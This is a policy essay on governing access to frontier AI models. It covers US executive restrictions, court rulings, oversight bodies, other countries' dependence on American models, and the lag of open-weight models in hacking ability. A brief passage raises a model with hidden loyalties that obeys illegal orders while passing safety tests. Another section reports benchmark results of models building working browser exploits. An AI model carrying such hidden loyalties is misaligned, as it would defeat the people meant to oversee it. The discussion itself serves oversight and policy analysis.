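Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers what would follow if the first organisation to build AGI became powerful enough to act as a world government, and concludes that this possibility favours a project led by a coalition of democratic governments, under a temporary arrangement with an end date, over a private one. This conflicts with the earlier analysis less than it seems to, because the case for several projects assumes that they can keep each other in check. If one organisation is going to dominate anyway, it matters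 more who governs it.

### Safeguards inside a single project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, assumes that the US government has already centralised development, and asks how to make the project safer. The seven proposed features are:

1. channels for reporting dangers and disagreeing with superiors
2. rules for pausing
3. a board with binding authority
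4. internal audit and separate risk monitoring
5. a division that tracks rival countries and prepares for crises
6. research into verifying international agreements
7. limits on using AI to speed up the project's own research.

Some proposals would make it harder for leaders to hide misconduct. A worker who disagreed with a safety decision could take the matter to a panel and stay anonymous by having a representative speak for them. This process is based on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, in which a three-person panel reviews technical objections and the employee can appeal. Even a junior engineer could halt a training run, although extending the pause would require approval from increasingly senior people and finally the board.

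Congress would create the AGI board and give it authority over large training runs and important internal uses. Before each major stage, technical teams would have to present evidence that continuing was safe, and the board could approve that stage only by a supermajority. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests choosing members the way the government chooses them for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president nominates up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The nuclear board can only make recommendations, which the Energy Department may reject, whereas the AGI board's decisions would be binding.

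These safeguards mainly protect against accidents. The board would judge whether a model was technically safe and leave decisions about its strategic use to others. The paper excludes the wider problem of concentrated power from its scope, though it recommends that the crisis division plan for a power grab from within. A model that reliably obeyed a president's illegal orders might pass many technical tests. The board would need explicit authority to ask whose orders a model follows and to inspect its training for hidden loyalties. It would also need a say over who outside the project could use the model, which none of the seven features provides.

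### Punishing a disfavoured company

The Cato Institute argued in October 2026 that the executive can take a model off the market without publishing its reasons, applying set criteria, meeting any threshold or hearing an appeal. It warned that a president could therefore punish a company for making a model that seems "too woke" and call the decision a security measure.

Cato cites a warning from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator with Anthropic and now vice chair of the White House's AI task force. Michael said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that didn't "cooperate". Such a threat can pressure companies into agreements that are supposed to be voluntary. Cato also reports that the Federal Trade Commission intends to treat ideological bias in a model as a deceptive practice under Section 5. Free Systems wants to use the same provision to hold developers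 to their promises, so a legal tool for enforcing fair access might also let officials police the opinions expressed in a model's output.

FIRE's objection is partly about users. Coleman said in The National's *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (2026) that developers and users have a constitutional right to share and receive information, and asked what factors officials were using to choose who got access. This argument is strongest when a restriction covers a whole model, as the one in June did, and much weaker when a restriction only stops a model from writing attack code.

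FIRE, Cato and three other groups also supported Anthropic's California lawsuit in the *Brief of Amici Curiae FIRE et al* (2026). They described the Pentagon's action as part of a wider pattern that included penalties on Harvard and pressure against an app that reports sightings of immigration officers. They argued that other companies would learn to keep quiet. Judge Lin had written in March that officials seemed driven "by a desire to make an example of Anthropic".

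The evidence of political punishment is therefore substantial in the Pentagon dispute, although the appeals court in Washington disagreed with Judge Lin about the motive. There is little such evidence for the June restrictions. OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the Pentagon, yet officials limited GPT-5.6 in the same month, and they lifted both restrictions within three weeks. But Cato's argument doesn't depend on anyone having abused the power yet. If officials never publish their reasons, outsiders will find it hard to tell an honest security decision from a vindictive one.

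### Who could abuse access, and who could stop them

| Arrangement | Who could abuse access | Who could detect it | Who could stop it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private choice | Executives, by favouring partners or keeping a model for themselves | Rejected applicants, employees and rivals; hardly anyone for internal use | The government, courts, or a rival with a similar model | Evidence that the government can intervene; reasoning about favouritism |
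| Independent regulator | Commissioners close to the industry, or a president who can dismiss them | Applicants, journalists and legislators, if the regulator publishes its reasons | Courts and Congress | Evidence from other industries; reasoning for AI |
| Executive control | The president and senior officials | The affected company; users only if it speaks out | Courts and Congress, usually after the harm has begun | Evidence from 2026, with courts divided on motive |
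| State ownership | Whoever controls the government | Employees, inspectors and legislators with security clearance | Congress and courts; no rival if there is only one project | Mostly reasoning, with some historical evidence |

The entries on who could abuse access identify opportunities for abuse but don't estimate how often it would occur. For private choice, ENISA's experience is evidence that a developer can leave an applicant without a full explanation, but not that Anthropic was favouring anyone. The evidence for the regulator's weaknesses comes from cases such as the airline board that Alfred Kahn helped to abolish. Burleson's removal of the Commercial Cable Company's directors is an example of a government using control of a network against a company that resisted, but it happened in 1918 and had nothing to do with a coup.

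Detecting abuse by the executive has proved difficult. On August 7 the legal group Protect Democracy requested the text of the government's review framework, and later narrowed the request to four groups of documents, including those that identify the trusted partners. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that on October 30 the government refused to release any of the 60 pages it had found, including the seven-page framework. Even if the hacking tests must stay secret, it is hard to see how every page about legal authority and participation would help an attacker. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* objects that the executive is choosing companies and customers without oversight from Congress or the public. "Choosing" may be too strong a word for a voluntary review, but outsiders can't tell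 without the documents.

### Reports to Congress and review by judges

Congress could require officials to report every restriction to committees in both houses within a few days, giving the reason, the users affected and an end date. The duty should cover informal requests too, since OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 without an order. Members of both parties would need to see the classified parts. Such reports work best when the president's opponents control at least one house, as Democrats will from January 2027, because a Congress loyal to the president might not read them.

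Judges don't depend on the next election, but they are slow. Judge Lin took 17 days to block the Pentagon's measures temporarily and more than five months to rule on them. The June suspension lasted 18 days, so a company could win a case over a similar suspension long after its customers had regained access. Anthropic did sue the Pentagon, so Cato goes too far in saying that a company has no way to challenge a decision in court when the reasoning is secret. But Anthropic had unusually good evidence, because officials had explained their anger in public posts and an internal memo. If officials were more discreet, a judge would have less evidence to examine.

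Congress could remove the exemption that keeps most export control decisions out of the ordinary review process, at least for AI models. A judge could read the classified reasons in private and reject a restriction that had no reason behind it.

### Staggered appointments after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Many American regulators have had members with long, overlapping terms, so no president could quickly replace them all. The Supreme Court greatly weakened this protection on June 29, 2026, when it ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without giving a good reason, even though Congress had given them staggered seven-year terms. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) explains that the ruling applies to most agencies that make rules, enforce them or judge cases.

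The Federal Reserve is an exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided 5–4 the same day, the court said the Fed doesn't exercise executive power in the relevant sense and left one of its governors in office for now. Congress could try to design an AI regulator like the Fed, but the justices relied heavily on the country's tradition of independent central banking, and an agency that ordered companies to release or withhold models couldn't claim that tradition.

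The ruling affects several proposals for public control. The dissenting justices expected agencies including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one of the models for Hastings-Woodhouse's board, to lose their protection. The bill Senator Sanders introduced eleven days before the decision limits the dismissal of the fund's commissioners, but those limits may not survive if a court decides that voting the public's shares is an executive power. A private standards body like the one Hassabis proposes might be safer from direct dismissals, but the president could still replace the officials supervising it.

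The president also has no power to remove state regulators. This is an argument against the part of OpenAI's blueprint that would override state laws on the same risks, because overriding them would leave a single federal authority whose leaders the president could dismiss.

### Equal access for oversight bodies

An inspector who can't use the model under inspection has to trust the people who can. The civil-liberties groups' brief mentions that a judge on the court overseeing secret surveillance had difficulty getting full accounts of the programmes and checking whether the government complied. Frontier models could widen the gap between agencies and their overseers, because an agency could use one to plan an operation or search millions of records while its supervising committee still read documents by hand.

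Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing the strongest systems among several institutions so that no small group has sole access. Congress could apply this within the government by guaranteeing its own auditors, the courts' technical advisers and inspectors general access to any model an agency uses, at the same time and with the same capabilities. Hosted access would usually be enough, without the weights, but they would also need records of how the agency had used the model, which matter more for finding abuse than the model does.

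A few dozen vetted auditors would add little to the risk of a leak, since thousands of people already have access to restricted cyber models. Keeping the auditors independent is a bigger problem. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025, so at least some of the people with equal access should answer to Congress, so that the president can't fire them.

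## How control in one country affects users elsewhere

Auditors who answer to Congress work for American voters, and so would an American regulator, public wealth fund or nationalised lab. A hospital in Leeds or a bank in Lagos may depend on the same models but has no say in how any of these bodies are run. Better oversight in Washington could still help foreign users, for instance if officials published the criteria that foreign applicants had to meet. But nobody in the American system has a duty to foreign users, and an official who must weigh a risk to Americans against a service for foreigners will usually protect the Americans.

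Foreign customers could do almost nothing about the June directive. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had written to Anthropic, not to them. They would also have had little to argue in an American court, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. Their contracts offered little help either, because a supplier who withdraws a model when the law requires it usually owes the customer nothing, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* (University of Surrey, August 2026). Companies that used the models through a large cloud platform lost them too, because the duty to comply fell on Anthropic.

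Users can rarely switch to a supplier in a third country. According to an index cited in the paper, the United States and China hold about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI and produce all fifty top-ranked models.

### Britain's exposure

Britain has more AI expertise than most countries but still depends on American models. Google DeepMind began in London, but its parent company is American. The British government has committed £2 billion to expanding public computing twentyfold by 2030. The Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain can pay for testing expertise, skilled people and the means to run models itself, but that no amount of spending can guarantee American models will stay available.

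The paper describes the risk to infrastructure as mostly a future one. The recorded AI-assisted attacks exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services, so spending on basic security almost certainly protects a small country more than spending the same amount on training a model. That advice still looks right, but the risk is now more immediate. In late November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham disclosed that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, which had to take some services offline (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026).

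Woodward and Rogoyski recommend several cheaper kinds of independence for countries without a frontier developer. The costs below are their rough estimates, and no option provides complete independence.

| What a country can buy | Rough cost | What it helps with | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities for running open or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Sudden loss of a foreign hosted model | Work that needs the strongest model |
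| Legal control over data, and power to audit AI systems | Modest | Foreign access to sensitive data | Loss of the service itself |
| Open models adapted to national languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | Needs that the world market neglects | Dependence on whoever publishes the original model |
| Staff to test and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Inability to judge what a model can do | Models that the developer won't let them test |

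### Why few governments should try to match the frontier

The Economist argues that a state-backed attempt to catch up with American frontier models "would be doomed". OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised well over $100 billion, and a project that spent much less wouldn't be credible. The magazine also doubts that governments are good at risky research, citing Quaero, a rival to Google that France and Germany announced in 2005 and that is now largely forgotten.

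Cost is the stronger of these arguments, since the American atomic programme was risky research too. Woodward and Rogoyski add that a country would have to keep paying. Better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a determined government can always build last year's model, but the leading developers will have built better ones by then.

Australia waited two months for Mythos Preview. Its defence minister, Richard Marles, called the June controls "teething problems" but also said the country should "build some agency" in AI. The United States Studies Centre, a think tank at the University of Sydney, notes that France, Japan, India and several other countries have invested billions in domestic AI without producing a model comparable to the leading American or Chinese ones. It recommends that Australia invest instead in critical minerals,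 data centres and specialised training data, and press Washington to give trusted allies priority. Britain was reportedly lobbying for a list of approved countries.

Such a list would suit Australia and Britain but do nothing for Kenya or Bolivia, whose hospitals run much of the same software and have fewer people to defend it. Belfield's allied partnership would give member governments a vote, but it wouldn't help countries outside it either.

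European leaders have been more alarmed. President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral AI, asked what would happen to a country's factories if America cut it off. The European Union hopes to raise €200 billion for AI, partly to build four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. One of xAI's sites already has about 550,000. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Europe will have to import the chips and that its industrial electricity costs roughly twice as much as America's.

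The gigafactories could still be useful as insurance, because a country needs computing power to run any model, including an open one. The Economist favours local data centres for this reason and argues that most countries could attract them without subsidies by approving them faster. A new site waits an average of three years for a grid connection in Britain and three and a half in Germany, compared with two in the United States.

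### What dependent countries can bargain with

Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to treat access to frontier models like energy supplies and seek standing agreements, with published criteria for restrictions, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies and some remedy when access ends. In return, a country could offer something the producers need. For example, the Netherlands has ASML, the leading maker of the machines that print advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of the chips. The Economist suggests that a country could also agree to host data centres if the developer promises it the same models as America gets. Even an ordinary large customer has some influence, because developers that earn a lot abroad have reason to lobby against restrictions.

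These levers give countries some influence, but using them can also harm the country that does so. If the Dutch government withheld chipmaking machines over a delayed model, it would hurt one of its own most important companies. A developer also needs its government's permission to keep a promise of equal treatment, and Anthropic didn't have that permission in June.

Promises between governments may not be fully credible either. The United States once deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal and kept the ability to block access to it in a crisis. Europe then paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski expect unexplained AI restrictions to cause similar duplication. They advise the United States to explain its decisions and to let allied cyber agencies and infrastructure operators keep access when it restricts everyone else.

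The paper recommends that individual organisations use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and keep an open-weight fallback that they regularly practise switching to. Finding two suitable suppliers is difficult because two American suppliers can fail at the same time, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's restrictions in June showed, and few British hospitals would send patient records to a Chinese company's servers. The fallback is therefore the most useful part of the recommendation, and its value depends on how good open models are.

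### How far open models trail

The gap between the best open and closed models depends on how it is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) dates an open model's lag from the first publicly available closed model to reach its score on an index of general ability. On December 3, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka leaves out models that developers keep private or restrict, so open models are probably further behind the strongest model in existence. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, also suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks indicate.

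The gap is wider for hacking. In October, Barry's comparison for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is the source of the summer estimate of four to seven months. The four-month figure comes from short tasks and the seven-month figure from long simulated attacks. AISI considers the seven-month figure weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

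The Chinese company Moonshot AI brought the issue to wider attention on July 16, when it released Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, and promised to publish the weights by July 27. By Raschka's measure, the model was 95 days behind when the weights came out. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results of joint testing by the British and American governments. Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven. In a separate test with 41 flaws in Google's Chrome browser, the best closed models gained full control of the browser using about twenty of the flaws, while Kimi K3 never did.

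That second result was soon out of date. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and Anthropic tested it on the same set of Chrome flaws. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that the model produced complete working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic has a commercial interest in warnings about open rivals, but here it reported that a free model nearly equalled one it had restricted four months earlier.

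Open models also have practical limits as a fallback. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 specialised chips, far more than a hospital would own. Most users would need a national facility or a cloud company to run it for them, and a government could pressure the cloud company.

### How much time a restriction buys

Once anyone can download an equally capable model, restricting the original no longer keeps the ability from attackers. If open models trail the original by *g* months and a defender waits *w* months for access, the defender has a head start of *g* − *w* months, part of which goes to making repairs.

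Suppose *g* is 6.5 months, the middle of Barry's range. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, so an open equivalent would arrive in late October. Suppose also that each repair takes three months, roughly the usual 90-day period.

| Defender | Wait for access | Head start | Time left to find flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing launch partner | None | 6.5 months | 3.5 months |
| Australia | 2 months | 4.5 months | 1.5 months |
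| ENISA | About 5 months | 1.5 months | None |

If the gap is only four months, as the Chrome results suggest, a launch partner has one month to look for flaws and Australia has no time to do so. ENISA would have received access after the open equivalent appeared.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The average gap applies to this particular ability. One open model could do unusually well or badly at hacking.
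- Attackers have no quicker route, such as stealing the weights, getting round the safeguards of a public model or using another developer's model.
- The restriction doesn't change the gap. It might lengthen it, because competitors can't distil a model they can't query.
- Users install repairs as soon as they are ready.

The last assumption is the most doubtful. In a test listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 analysed security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and used them to build working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. A published fix can therefore help attackers until users receive it.

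Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported in late November that the gap might grow to nine months, because the United States had tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and American developers had become better at blocking distillation. A launch partner would then gain two and a half months, but defenders abroad would gain as much only if they didn't also have to wait longer for access.

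### The exemption for open models

Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, cite three unnamed people who said the American framework for reviewing new models wouldn't apply to open-weight ones. The framework's text is still secret, so outsiders can't check it for exceptions.

The exemption for open models was easier to defend in early August, when they were clearly weaker at hacking. After GLM-5.3, the exemption means officials may examine a hosted model that its developer can still withdraw, while an open model that nobody can recall gets no review. A voluntary American process probably couldn't have reached a Chinese developer anyway.

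The exemption helps foreign users, but it may not last. In July the administration was reportedly considering limits on Americans' use of Chinese open models. Founders and companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, publicly defended open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly arguing against them in Washington. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) warns that if allies had to adopt such limits, a country would depend on the same government for both its main supply and its fallback. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise storing the weights domestically, because those copies would still work even if new rules made them illegal to use.

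### How China steers its developers

A country that relies on Chinese open models depends on the Chinese government for the next version. The Cairo Review calls China's approach "state steering", meaning that officials direct private AI companies without taking them over. They can require a company to register its models, decide how much state-backed computing power it gets, offer it government contracts and give it guidance through Communist Party channels.

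China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require any company whose public service could shape opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and register its algorithms. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they give users abroad no more rights than American law does.

The supply of computing power gives officials a less visible kind of control over developers. The government agency that oversees China's largest state companies is pushing them to build more data centres, and the current five-year plan provides for the state to buy and lease computing services. A private developer that needs this computing power has good reason to follow official priorities.

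Private ownership remains official policy in China, and a 2025 law on the private economy reaffirmed it. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has practical reasons to keep it. China's best developers need talented engineers, commercial customers and freedom to experiment, and a takeover could drive the engineers away. The greater risk, in its view, is that state guidance gradually becomes heavy enough to slow the companies down. Beijing might go further if a developer became indispensable and resisted guidance, or in a crisis over Taiwan. Even then, the Cairo Review expects Beijing to tighten licensing and limit foreign access to models before seizing any developer.

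American restrictions make Chinese models more attractive abroad, because a user who has downloaded the weights doesn't need the US government's permission. But Chinese companies and officials can reverse the decision to publish weights. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that the Chinese government might do so if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

### The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

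Two international initiatives in November 2026 could have dealt with access between countries. The first, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), begins by endorsing advanced AI that is "widely available to all". According to Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), the safety commitments announced with the call cover independent evaluations, warnings about serious incidents and the duties of developers, who should disclose known risks and be able to shut their models down. The reported terms don't cover which countries should get a model or what notice they should receive before losing it. A reliable way to shut a model down is sensible for safety, but it also makes an order like June's easier to carry out.

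France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the Paris Call, along with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. Britain and Japan took part in the meeting, as did the US Treasury secretary, but none of the three countries signed. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or penalties in the French announcement. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA said the call lacks teeth.

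Burnham proposed the Manchester Compact on November 30, for Britain's year leading the G20 group of large economies. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and incidents, independent experts can check their work, and AI is used for good purposes and kept from "bad actors". None of the four covers fair access between countries, and a government could cite the last one to justify restricting access.

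Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of AISI, whose budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart. This could help a smaller government judge a model, though that government would still need the developer's permission to test a closed one. The compact has no agreed text yet, so Australia or another dependent country could still propose a rule on notice and appeals. Burnham hopes leaders will sign the compact in November 2027. But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block such a rule, and President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.
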